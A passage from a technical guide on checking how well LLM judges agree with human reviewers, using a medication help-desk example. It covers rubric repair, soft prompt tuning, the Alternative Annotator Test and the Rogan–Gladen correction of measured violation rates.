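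3. Ask them to name the point in dispute and say whether any clause addresses it. If none does, the policy may be missing a clause.
4. If a clause does address the point, ask whether it supports only one of the verdicts. If so, the other verdict is an error. If a careful reader could defend both, the clause is unclear.

The policy's author has to decide whether to add a missing clause. If the author thinks the reviewers' point shouldn't count, the reviewers' verdict was an error.

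| Finding | Example from the help desk | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The judge passes "the label says two, but three is fine for you". | Change the prompt, the training or the model, then rerun the clause tests. |
| Reviewer error | A reviewer forgets clause 2 and flags a reply that only repeats the packet. | Correct the verdict and retrain the reviewer on that clause. |
| Unclear clause | The reply repeats the dose on the packet but leaves out the warning beneath it. | Rewrite the clause with an example on each side of the line, and relabel the cases it affects. |
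| Missing clause | The reply suggests borrowing a friend's prescription. | Add a clause if the author agrees, and relabel the cases it affects. |

The reference labels need the same scrutiny. If the adjudicators decide that a reviewer was right and the label was wrong, the developer should correct the label, or the next version of the judge will learn the mistake again.

The judge passed the reply to the woman with poor kidneys, but two of the three nurses flagged it. The disagreement was over whether it matters that she mentioned a condition that could change the safe dose. No clause addresses that. Clause 2 permits repeating a label and doesn't specify to whom, so the judge applied the policy correctly and the nurses found a gap in it.

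The author could fill the gap by adding the sentence "Clause 2 does not apply if the person mentions a condition, a pregnancy or another medicine that could change the safe dose." The reference labels for her case and similar ones then become "violates". The developer should pair her case with a near-boundary case in which the desk gives the same reply to a woman who mentions no condition. If the judge still answers "complies" in the original case with the new sentence in its prompt, the judge has made an error. This could easily happen, since the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* kept most of their verdicts even when the criterion was reversed.

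The diagnosis could change if the packet told people with kidney disease to ask a doctor and the desk left that line out. The dispute would then be about whether quoting part of a label counts as repeating its directions, and clause 2 would be unclear on that point.

### Tuning the judge to what reviewers do

One way to close the gap is to train the judge on the reviewers' own verdicts, which Janusko and colleagues did with soft prompt tuning. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed in front of the text. The model processes them like words, but they don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights, so the developer can store a small soft prompt for each task.

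The researchers used 32 vectors for each judge and criterion. Three annotators had rated every chatbot reply from 1 to 5 on toxicity, bias and personalisation. The researchers trained the judges on 9,615 replies to reproduce the rounded average rating, then tested them on 1,941 others. For all 12 combinations of four models and three criteria, alpha was higher than when the same model used a short written rubric.

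Part of the improvement came from correcting very bad starting points. Llama 3.1 8B began with an alpha of −0.539 on toxicity, partly because it read the scale backwards. Reversing its ratings would have given 0.391. Replacing the short rubric with the annotators' full guideline brought it to 0.644 without any training, and took Qwen 3.5 9B from −0.398 to 0.757. The tuned judges also beat the guideline, which is the fairer comparison. (For each model and criterion, the researchers reported the better of two ways of starting the training, as measured on the test set. This favours the tuned judges, although most of the gains held up when they repeated the training with other random seeds.)

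Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric from both training and testing. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly better without it, by 0.03 to 0.08, though the researchers also restricted its answers to the five valid scores, which may explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B got worse, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. So at least one judge could match the annotators with no policy in its prompt. Such a judge would need retraining if the shop changed its definition of toxicity, just like a classifier that never sees the policy. The researchers didn't test whether the judges that kept the rubric would respond to a change in it. They also say their results can't separate knowledge of the task from the habits of these annotators.

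### Showing the judge human annotations

Tamber and colleagues put people's annotations in the judge's prompt instead of training the judge. Their dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages by AI agents, with 3,516 annotations from 599 people. In each annotation, a person marks whether either message leaks private information or omits something useful, and explains why. When the judge evaluates a new message, its prompt includes annotations of other messages written for the same request, with an instruction to treat those annotations as guidance.

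The annotations made four judges agree more with one another, raising their average kappa from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. To check whether the judges also became more accurate, the researchers carefully labelled 60 messages themselves.

| What the judge saw | Kappa on leaks | Kappa on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other message in the pair | 0.54 | 0.37 |
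| Annotations of both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| (Majority of the annotators, without a judge) | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The row with only the other message's annotations is the fair test, because a judge that sees both sets can copy people's verdicts on the message it is judging. In that row, agreement with the researchers' labels on leaks rose by 0.09, while agreement among the judges had risen by 0.24 on a different set of messages. The annotations seem to have improved the judges' agreement with each other more than their correctness, although 60 messages are too few to be sure.

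The method also needs annotations for each request. These are available on a fixed benchmark, where many models answer the same requests, but a help desk gets new questions every day. The method there would have to use annotations from similar cases. When Majumdar and colleagues showed models the most similar past decisions, the models flagged too much.

### Revising the rubric

Liu and colleagues changed the written criteria instead. They chose 50 moments from group discussions, and 20 annotators voted on which of two interventions was better, with four votes for each moment. The researchers saw that the annotators first considered the state of the conversation, so the revised rubric requires the judge to classify the conversation as one of six states, such as "stalled" or "confused", and quote evidence for its choice before it looks at the interventions. The rubric also caps the score of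 any intervention that misdescribes the discussion. The judge's kappa with the majority vote rose from 0.29 to 0.70.

That improvement is impressive for so few votes, but the account of the revision doesn't mention a separate test set. The 0.70 is therefore best treated as a score on the data used for tuning, and overfitting could account for some of it. The judge matched the majority on 80% of the 50 moments, including every moment with a clear majority. The ten disagreements must therefore be on moments where the annotators split two against two and the judge picked a side. Further work on the rubric couldn't remove these disagreements, because those moments have no majority to match.

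| Repair | Example of the gain | What people supply | After a change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt tuning | Llama 3.1 8B on toxicity: alpha from 0.644 (full guideline) to about 0.75 | Ratings of thousands of cases | New ratings and more training, unless tests show that the judge follows the edited text |
| Human annotations in the prompt | Leaks: average kappa from 0.45 to 0.54 | Annotations for each request | Old annotations may contradict the new text |
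| Revised rubric | Facilitation: kappa from 0.29 to 0.70 | 200 votes on 50 cases | Edit the text and retest |

The tasks and measures differ, so the gains don't show which repair works best. It still makes sense to revise the text first, because the policy's author can read the new criterion and reject it. Training on verdicts would have taught the judge to consider the state of the conversation, but nobody would have learned that the policy was missing this criterion. Tuning makes more sense for the errors that remain, such as when a judge understands the criteria but gives scores that are too low.

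As with RuleForge, revising a policy for consistency can change what it requires. He et al. had a language model rewrite a rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new rule was that a response must not "promote or condone" them. Disagreement almost disappeared, and most of the seven people who checked the rewrite saw no substantial change in meaning. But a history essay that describes slavery without condemning it breaks the original rule and complies with the new one.

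### When the text and the reviewers conflict

If the help desk's policy writer refuses to add the sentence about medical conditions, and the nurses keep flagging replies that the policy permits, a developer has to choose whether the judge should follow the written policy or match the nurses' verdicts.

The best argument for the text is that people can read it. A person who writes the desk's replies can check them against three clauses, and can appeal if the judge gets one wrong. Nobody can do that with the unwritten habits of a group of nurses, which may change when the group does. If the text is bad, the author can amend it openly. He et al. point out that legislatures and agencies do the same when they revise unclear rules and leave a record of why.

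Matching a judge to human reviewers also requires deciding which reviewers to follow, because they disagree with each other. In *PrivacyAlign*, two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked private information (kappa 0.56). Tamber and colleagues put human judgment at the centre of their work, but they measured the accuracy of the annotators' majority against their own more careful labels.

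The best argument for the reviewers is that no policy author can foresee every case. Criteria drift suggests that people discover some of their criteria only by looking at outputs, so a policy written beforehand will always lack some of them. Courts face the same problem, and legal doctrine gives them ways to look beyond a rule's literal words. Purposivists interpret a rule by its aim, and the absurdity doctrine lets a court depart from a provision when no reasonable person could endorse the result. The help desk presumably forbids personal dosage advice to protect people from unsafe doses. Quoting a standard dose to a woman with poor kidney function works against that aim, even if clause 2 permits it.

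For some concepts, there is even more reason to side with the reviewers. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment partly defines what a privacy violation is, because a disclosure that is fine to make to a doctor can be wrong to make to an employer. If nearly everyone involved thinks a disclosure is inappropriate, a judge that labels it appropriate is using the word incorrectly.

That last argument is convincing, but only for clauses that refer to people's expectations. If a policy forbids "rude" replies or "inappropriate" disclosures, the reviewers' verdicts are evidence of what the clause means, so following them is a way of following the text. Clause 2, however, states its own criterion. A judge that changed the criterion to suit the nurses would be changing the policy without the author's consent, so it should answer "complies" and the developer should report the conflict to the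 author. In the meantime, the desk can avoid sending out replies that most of its nurses consider unsafe by having a nurse check any reply that quotes a dose to someone with a medical condition. The judge doesn't need to change its verdict for this.

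## How much agreement is enough

After measuring a judge's agreement with reviewers, a developer still has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use. The developer can base that decision on a fixed percentage of agreement, a scale that assigns verbal labels to kappa values, parity with human reviewers, or the consequences of the judge's errors. The same judge can meet one of these standards and fail another.

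### Fixed percentages and verbal scales

*Align evals to human feedback*, Arize's guide for users of its evaluation software, describes an assistant that revises a judge's prompt, compares the judge's labels with human labels, and stops once agreement reaches "the ideal 75-85% range". The guide gives no reason for that range. It also recommends checking precision and recall for each label, which is more useful than the fixed range.

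A fixed agreement threshold doesn't account for how common violations are, so a judge that always answers "complies" can easily exceed it when violations are rare. It also doesn't account for sampling error. Arize asks for at least 50 to 100 labelled examples, but if a judge agrees with the human labels on 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval is 71% to 87%, which is wider than the target range.

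Verbal scales assign words to ranges of kappa values. The statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known one in their 1977 paper *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

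Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. They had no evidence that "substantial" agreement is enough for any particular purpose.

Labels such as "moderate" also don't show which errors a judge makes. The help desk's original and cautious judges would both count as "moderate", although the original missed five times as many violations. The law students hardly ever disagreed about the legal steps, yet their agreement would count as only "slight".

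### The Alternative Annotator Test

Parity means that the judge does about as well as the reviewers it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people label a random sample of cases, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same cases.
2. Leave out one person. For each case, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
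3. Count the cases on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and the cases on which the person's share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. Divide each count by the number of cases.
4. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's rate. The judge beats that person if its own rate is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

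Suppose three nurses and the judge label 100 help-desk replies, and the developer compares the first nurse and the judge against the other two nurses. She and the judge tie on 80 replies, she is closer to the other nurses on 12, and the judge is closer on 8. Ties count for both, so her rate is 92% and the judge's is 88%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge only has to be significantly above 72%, so it passes easily. With a margin of 0.1, it has to be significantly above 82%, and the difference between 88% and 82% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

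The choice of margin can therefore decide whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The margin represents the savings from using a model, so it is largest for experts, who cost the most. This gives the judge the most leeway against the best reviewers, which may suit a research project on a budget but would be hard to defend for medical emergencies. The researchers accept any margin that the user can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. When they varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed above 0.3 and nearly every model failed below 0.05.

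With the recommended margins, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets, sometimes only with a particular prompting method. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. A more lasting finding is that results varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on criteria about colour but did poorly on criteria about shape. A judge could also reach parity on one clause of a policy and fall well short on another.

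The standard version of the test can also pass a judge that misses every violation, if violations are rare. Suppose the 100 replies include five violations and all three nurses get every reply right. A judge that always answers "complies" ties with each nurse on 95 replies and loses on five. Under the test, it still beats all three nurses, even with a margin of 0.1.

Something similar happened in the experiments with a dataset of summaries, 89% of which people gave the top mark for consistency. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly top marks and passed on that criterion, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to rare labels in such cases, and a help desk would certainly need to.

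### Cases labelled by different people

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each label, and each person should label at least 30 cases. Many datasets don't meet these conditions, because crowd workers label only a few cases each or nobody recorded their identities. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that requires only that each case have at least three human labels.

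The developer draws a random sample of the cases, with replacement, picks three human labels for each one and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. The developer then replaces one label per case with the judge's and calculates alpha again. After repeating this several hundred times, the developer checks whether the judge lowered alpha by less than a margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. For panels of three, the margin is:

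margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among the people)

If alpha among the people is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so alpha has to stay above 0.67 when the judge joins the panel. Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that always answers "complies" fails the test. In the example with three perfect nurses and five violations, adding that judge would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 cases are often enough. In simulations with known correct answers, the test passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the people when it used 100 cases, and 98% when it used 200. It passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. On real data, judges that passed with 300 cases needed about 115 on average to pass.

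A help desk should probably plan for more than 100 cases. The main simulations used four possible labels and six human labels per case, and the researchers report that tasks need more cases when they have only two possible labels or fewer human labels per case. A random sample of 100 replies would also contain only about five violations.

One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Taking the best of several prompting methods raised this to 95 (47%), though choosing the method after seeing the results inflates that figure somewhat. Passing depended more on the task than on the model. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on hate speech or persuasion.

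One image dataset came with separate correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed the test were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, but it comes from a task on which people were 94% accurate.

### When parity is too weak

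Parity with human agreement is a low bar when people often disagree. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, the judge's kappa with the people was at least 0.405, slightly above the 0.395 between the two people themselves. But those two people gave different yes-or-no verdicts on 9 of the 30 cases they shared. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right about 82% of the time, and a judge that only matched their accuracy would be wrong on nearly one case in five.

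Thirty cases are also too few to estimate the baseline precisely. The interval around the people's 70% agreement runs from 52% to 83%. Ambiguous categories may explain much of the disagreement, but that doesn't make the verdicts dependable.

A judge can also reach parity by sharing people's mistakes. If all three nurses overlook chest pain at the end of a long message, a judge that also overlooks it agrees with them perfectly. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shared errors. They recommend using it only when alpha among the human reviewers is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak reviewers to make a judge look good, and ask researchers to publish how well the reviewers agree with one another.

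Parity with a whole group can hide disagreement with part of it. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the parity test. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

The developer needs experts to settle the correct verdicts when reviewers make too many errors for the intended use, or when a clause requires knowledge the reviewers don't have. Emergency doctors could do this for clause 3, and the developer could then score both the judge and the nurses against those verdicts. If the judge and the nurses each miss 15% of emergencies, the judge does as well as the nurses, but both miss too many.

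If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge matches that expert better than less qualified people do. This shows which is the better substitute for the expert, but the judge might do better only because those people do badly, so its error rates matter too. Adjudication is less useful for clauses that depend on ordinary people's reactions, such as a ban on rudeness.

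### Counting the cost of errors

The remaining standard starts from what happens when the judge is wrong:

cost = missed violations × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

The table applies this to the three judges from the earlier example of 1,000 replies with 50 violations, assuming a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Misses | False alarms | Cost, in false alarms |
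|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.47 (moderate) | 25 | 25 | 275 |
| Always "complies" | 95% | 0 (slight) | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Cautious | 91.4% | 0.47 (moderate) | 5 | 81 | 131 |

The cautious judge has the lowest agreement, but its errors do by far the least total harm. The developer can choose it over the original judge without knowing exactly how harmful each error is. It makes 56 more false alarms and 20 fewer misses than the original, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 2.8 times as harmful as a false alarm.

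Weighting errors by their consequences has limits too. It assumes that the labels are correct, and the people who set the weights may not be the people the errors affect. A single weighted total, like overall accuracy, can also hide a clause that the judge handles badly, so each clause needs its own calculation. Even so, this is the only one of these standards that depends on what the developer will do with the verdicts, and it should usually decide whether agreement is high enough.

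### Correcting a measured violation rate

Even when a judge is highly accurate, its verdicts can give a badly wrong estimate of how often violations occur. Suppose the help desk sends 10,000 replies, 5% of them break the policy, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. About 94% of its verdicts would be correct, but it would flag 400 of the 500 violations and 475 of the 9,500 compliant replies, which gives a violation rate of 8.75% instead of 5%.

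| | Judge: violates | Judge: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Compliant replies | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The judge's accuracy is 94.25%, but it flags 8.75% of the 10,000 replies when only 5% violate the policy. Only 400 of its 875 flags are correct, or 46%. The other 475 are false alarms, and they outnumber the violations it catches because most replies are compliant.

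The reported rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

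For the help desk, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 5%.

The size of the correction depends on how common violations are. With the help desk's error rates, misses and false alarms would cancel out at a true violation rate of 20%. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier for detecting security vulnerabilities in AI agent add-ons had 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, close to the help desk's figures. But about a quarter of the add-ons were vulnerable, so the correction only raised the rate from 26.1% to 26.5%.

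Lower rates can change much more when corrected for the model's errors. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to look for signs of substance misuse in 2,977 UK police logs. The raw rate was 12.8%. The estimate fell to 5.0%, with an interval of 3.7% to 6.5%, after the researchers used human reviews to simulate the effect of the model's errors, a method related to Rogan–Gladen.

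On large platforms, violations can be much rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating content. If the true rate is 0.1%, and a judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant content, the reported rate will be almost double the true rate. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction when the false-alarm rate is at least a tenth of the reported violation rate. The help desk's false-alarm rate of 5% is more than half its reported violation rate of 8.75%, so by this rule the reported rate needs correcting.

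### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if the human labels are right and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled cases as on the cases it measures. The share of violations can differ between the labelled cases, or calibration set, and the measured cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is an advantage over some other methods.

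Prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's reported rate. Suppose half the help desk's calibration cases are violations. The judge would flag 42.5% of the calibration cases, which is 7.5 points too few. Adding 7.5 points to the judge's reported rate of 8.75% would give 16.25%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 5%.

Error rates measured on a calibration set don't carry over to real cases if the set's violations are easier to spot than real ones, as invented examples often are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to count how often peer reviewers made similar points. The researchers estimated the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers, but applied those rates to comparisons between human reviewers too. They call the assumption that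 the rates carry over "plausible but untested". For similar reasons, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification. If the help desk replaces its chatbot, the new chatbot's violations may be subtler than the old one's.

A judge with very low sensitivity can make the correction useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch, so no one could estimate from its verdicts how many defects it had missed. If a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 flagged one case in ten, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, a range the paper gives only as a rough illustration.

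The calibration set adds uncertainty of its own. If the judge evaluates n cases and people label m₁ violations and m₀ compliant cases for calibration, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate θ as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] ÷ (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. When violations are rare, the specificity term dominates. With 100 violations and 100 compliant replies in the calibration set, the help desk's interval would run from 0% to about 10.5%, even though the judge evaluated 10,000 replies. Adding 1,800 compliant replies to the calibration set would narrow the interval to about 3.5% to 6.5%.

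At that point, the judge may not be helping at all. If people labelled 2,000 randomly chosen replies, their labels alone would put the rate between about 4% and 6%, which is more precise than the corrected estimate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, at a true rate of 5%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on one benchmark of chatbot comparisons was good enough to do so, although GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels on an easier benchmark.

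A judge can still be worth using for repeated measurements. The help desk could calibrate it once and run it every day, whereas human labels would cost the same for every measurement. This works only while the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Three uses, three sets of requirements

When a judge is used to estimate a rate, stable, well-measured error rates matter more than accuracy on each case. The help desk's judge could be used this way even though most of its flags are wrong. Pinterest uses its judge's labels only for measurement, not to take action against posts or users. When the measured rate jumps, the team reruns the judge on the same content and has experts check the flags that affected the estimate most, in case labelling errors caused the jump.

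A judge used to choose which cases people review mainly needs high sensitivity, because nobody may look at the violations it misses. Reviewers who read the 875 replies it flagged would find 400 violations, whereas 875 random replies would contain about 44. Low precision is acceptable as long as the reviewers have time. A more cautious setting with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would miss 25 violations instead of 100 but would send 1,900 replies for review. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged replies, or the developer won't learn how many violations the judge is missing.

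A judge that decides without review needs much higher agreement, because nobody corrects its errors before they affect someone. The example judge's 94.25% accuracy is far too low for this use, since it would block 475 acceptable replies and send out 100 that break the policy. For 95% of its blocks to be correct at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to be about 99.8%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test it on roughly 1,350 compliant replies and get no false alarms.

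### Setting a minimum for each clause

A developer can set the minimum for each clause by deciding which error would do the most harm and how often it would be tolerable. The judge should have to show that its error rate is below that limit with 95% confidence, rather than merely score below it on the test. If the help desk wants its judge to decide without review, its limits could look like this:

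| Clause | Most harmful error | Highest acceptable rate | Cases needed if the judge makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dosage advice | Passing personal dosage advice | 10% | 29 violations |
| 2. Exception for labels | Blocking a reply that only repeats the packet | 5% | 59 compliant replies |
| 3. Emergencies | Passing a reply that fails to refer an emergency | 1% | 299 violations |

These limits are examples, and a real desk should set its own with people who understand the medical risks. Each clause also needs a limit on the opposite error. The developer should choose the number of cases before testing, because adding cases until the judge passes makes a lucky pass more likely. If the plan allows one missed emergency, the test needs 473 violations instead of 299.

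If the nurses themselves can't meet the limit for a clause when their labels are compared with the adjudicated ones, the clause may be unclear, and the developer should look at its wording before replacing the judge. A judge that passes on clauses 1 and 2 but fails on clause 3 can still be useful if the desk sends a nurse every message that might describe an emergency.

Pinterest also sets its requirements policy by policy. It starts publishing a violation rate only once the difference between the judge and the majority vote of three human labels is within that policy's tolerance. Afterwards, people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, and the team periodically tests the judge on fresh cases labelled by policy experts. Dobi and colleagues call retesting after every model update "non-negotiable", because the share of violations caught differed by more than ten percentage points between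 models.

A new model or a new prompt requires a full retest, since either can change the verdicts on any clause. After editing clause 2, the developer can start with the cases for that clause and its combinations with clauses 1 and 3, then run a smaller check on the rest. New medicines or a new chatbot require new cases. The desk should also retest on a fixed schedule, because a provider may update a model without notice. Such an update may explain why DeepSeek's score changed when Weng and colleagues repeated their test.
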